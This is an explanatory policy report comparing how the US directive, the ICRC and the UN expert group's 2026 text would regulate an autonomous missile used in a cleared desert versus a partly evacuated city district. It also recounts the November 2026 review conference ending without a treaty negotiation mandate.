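The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Operators must have an interface they can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

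The directive does not limit autonomous weapons to particular types of target, such as tanks or radars. It does not prohibit their use against people or require the area to be free of civilians. A reckless launch would still be unlawful, because US forces must follow the law of war in any case. But without such limits, the directive leaves the hardest questions about the box to the commander and the lawyers. It is also one department's policy, which the department can change without asking any other government.

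### What the ICRC wants to add

Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those aimed at people. For the rest, it wants a combination of limits:

- on targets, for example by allowing only objects that are military by nature;
- on the duration, area and scale of use, so that a person can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack;
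- on the situation, for example by allowing use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- on the relation between person and weapon, so that somebody can supervise it, intervene in time and switch it off.

The third limit is close to the argument for an empty area. The ICRC accepts that it matters whether the area is empty, but it asks for the other limits too.

In August 2026 the ICRC proposed wording for two of its recommendations. The first would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The second would prohibit weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and weapons whose target profile represents people. Like the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, this ban would not cover the desert missile or other weapons that respond to vehicles, even though vehicles such as tanks have crews.

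The ICRC gives several reasons for the ban. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded and surrendering soldiers. The weapons might also breach the rule against "no quarter", which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Police might adopt them too, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. And armed groups or criminals could acquire or modify them.

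Clearing a desert of civilians addresses part of the first reason, but not the part about surrender. The other reasons apply even in a cleared kill box, so the ICRC would prohibit the weapon itself, not only its use near civilians.

Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature excludes vehicles such as a lorry the enemy has borrowed, which may be back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. It does not protect civilians standing next to a tank.

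### The UN text: control without constant control

Paragraphs 11 and 12 of the June 2026 rolling text require human judgement and control over autonomous weapons, but they do not require a person to control the weapon directly at all times. Points 12A to 12D concern how forces should apply this requirement.

The text defines these weapons by their ability to select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, so it could hardly demand constant control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked governments in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control during selection and engagement, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects its target. The desert case would be an example of indirect control.

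An earlier version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, shows what indirect control could consist of. Its paragraph 7B deals with limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Limiting the number of engagements matters for a weapon that can strike repeatedly, since a commander may be able to foresee one strike in an area much better than the tenth. The December version also restricted autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature. That restriction was gone by the July draft, so the ICRC asked for it back. The ICRC also wanted to keep the draft's four points on applying human judgement and control, and warned governments not to lose their detail.

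Some delegations thought the drafting went too far. One proposal would have had people retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation replied that this seemed to impose constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible in practice. The phrase would have made a great difference to the desert missile, because a commander who cannot contact a weapon cannot act on a change of mind after 12 minutes, however good the original decision was.

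Türkiye went further on 4 September, when its delegate said, according to the United Nations transcript, that references to judgement and control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase. Türkiye also understood point 36(d) of the nearly final text to permit autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including self-protection and navigation. Other governments need not share this interpretation, but it shows how a state could accept the text and still launch the desert missile with no link.

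Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (January 2026) objected that the December version was too weak because it required human judgement and control without prohibiting weapons that inherently lack them. A force breaks a requirement by using a weapon badly, whereas a prohibition would stop any force from using a weapon that nobody can control, even in a carefully cleared area.

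Human Rights Watch also wanted the group to restore a deleted passage on making the weapon's effects predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use. The July draft had a similar requirement, which the ICRC supported. According to the United Nations, the chair later removed the word "adequate" as too ambiguous and added that the weapon's effects, as well as its operation, must be predictable. Under that wording, the desert commander would need to know both that the missile will reliably follow its software and what its strike will do to the surroundings.

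After the June version, UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft report of 7 July, a revision of 3 September and the final report, which the group adopted on 4 September. In the September revision, the chair dropped a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things. According to the United Nations transcript, he did so because some governments rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. Switzerland called what remained the minimum and warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package. The United States was broadly content with the approach but wanted the text to separate existing law accurately from everything else.

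Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that the final definition covers weapons capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The desert missile qualifies because striking a tank can kill its crew. Sari calls the report a diplomatic breakthrough but expects the questions its definition leaves open to return in any negotiations.

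### What the review conference decided

The final report gave governments a set of elements for a possible instrument. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva in November 2026, was to decide whether to negotiate one. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties. That is just over half of the parties, but decisions under the convention require consensus.

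The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November after delegates failed overnight to overcome Russian objections, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from several military powers, including the United States and Russia.

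The conference gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an international instrument by consensus. The previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (reproduced in UN, 2025), so the group may now draft the instrument itself. But the conference did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. The experts will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and any government that disagrees can withhold its consent.

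Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that sought a binding protocol and, by Bot Mutiny's account, wanted governments to negotiate it within a year. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and raised procedural objections. Türkiye had said in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

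The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. After ten years of discussion, Russia, the United States and Austria could all accept the same text in September, which is more than many observers would have expected. However, the states most likely to use such weapons have accepted no new legal duty. A commander who launches the desert missile in 2027 will be subject to the existing law of war and any policy their own government has adopted.

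### From the desert to an evacuated district

Suppose the same missile searches a city district of 2 km by 2 km for 20 minutes. The army announced an evacuation three days ago, and 98% of the district's about 40,000 residents left. The army's map shows the district as evacuated, but the other 800 residents are in cellars and flats, and 40 lorries, buses and other large vehicles are still in the streets.

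A rule that limits only area and time misses the main difference between the desert and the district, which is how many people and vehicles are in each. The time limit and target profile are the same in both places, and the district is a twenty-fifth of the size, so a limit on area would make it look safer. If the district contains no tank and the missile makes errors at the rates assumed in the earlier example, the missile has about an 80% chance of hitting one of the 40 vehicles there. If there is a tank, the missile may hit it as intended and also bring down a wall on a family in the cellar next door.

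The table assumes a careful clearance in the desert and no contact with the missile after launch in either place.

| Rules | Cleared desert | District declared evacuated |
|---|---|---|
| Boulanin and colleagues, 2020 | Limits and environment are under control, but supervision is missing | Only the limits are in place, since civilians remain |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Possible, after testing and senior review | No specific bar, but desert tests would not be enough, and the law of war still applies |
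| ICRC recommendations | Close to acceptable, but somebody should be able to supervise and deactivate the missile | Unacceptable, because civilians are present |
| UN expert group's text, 2026 | Probably possible, if judgement before launch is enough | Very doubtful, because the commander cannot reliably anticipate and limit the effects |

In the desert case, the main disagreement is over whether the missile needs a link to an operator. The US directive does not require one for this missile, and Türkiye reads the UN text as not requiring one either. The ICRC and Boulanin and colleagues both want supervision, but neither says that a person must approve each target. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require that approval.

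In the district, the rules would probably lead to similar results, but for different reasons. The ICRC's limit on situations of use depends on whether civilians are present, which the army's announcement does not change. The ICRC also points to a provision in the UN draft that prohibits use where a force cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. That should rule out this launch too, but a commander who believed the map might think the effects were perfectly foreseeable. Under the directive, the decision would depend on the tests and on the legal advice the commander received. The UN provision and the directive give an optimistic commander more freedom, and the evacuations described earlier give little reason for optimism.

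Adding a video link would bring the desert missile much closer to what the ICRC and Boulanin and colleagues ask for. The link would not be enough in the district, because an operator might notice a bus but could not see the people in the cellar.

The rules differ more when the target changes. Suppose the enemy has no tanks and fights on foot or from ordinary pick-up trucks, as forces in cities often do. The ICRC would prohibit an autonomous weapon that uses the human body as its target profile in both places, even if the desert held only enemy soldiers. It would also prohibit a profile of pick-up trucks, because they are not military by nature. The directive contains neither restriction, and the July draft of the UN text didn't either. The ICRC's attempt to add them to the UN text is likely to be among the first disputes when the experts meet again in 2027.
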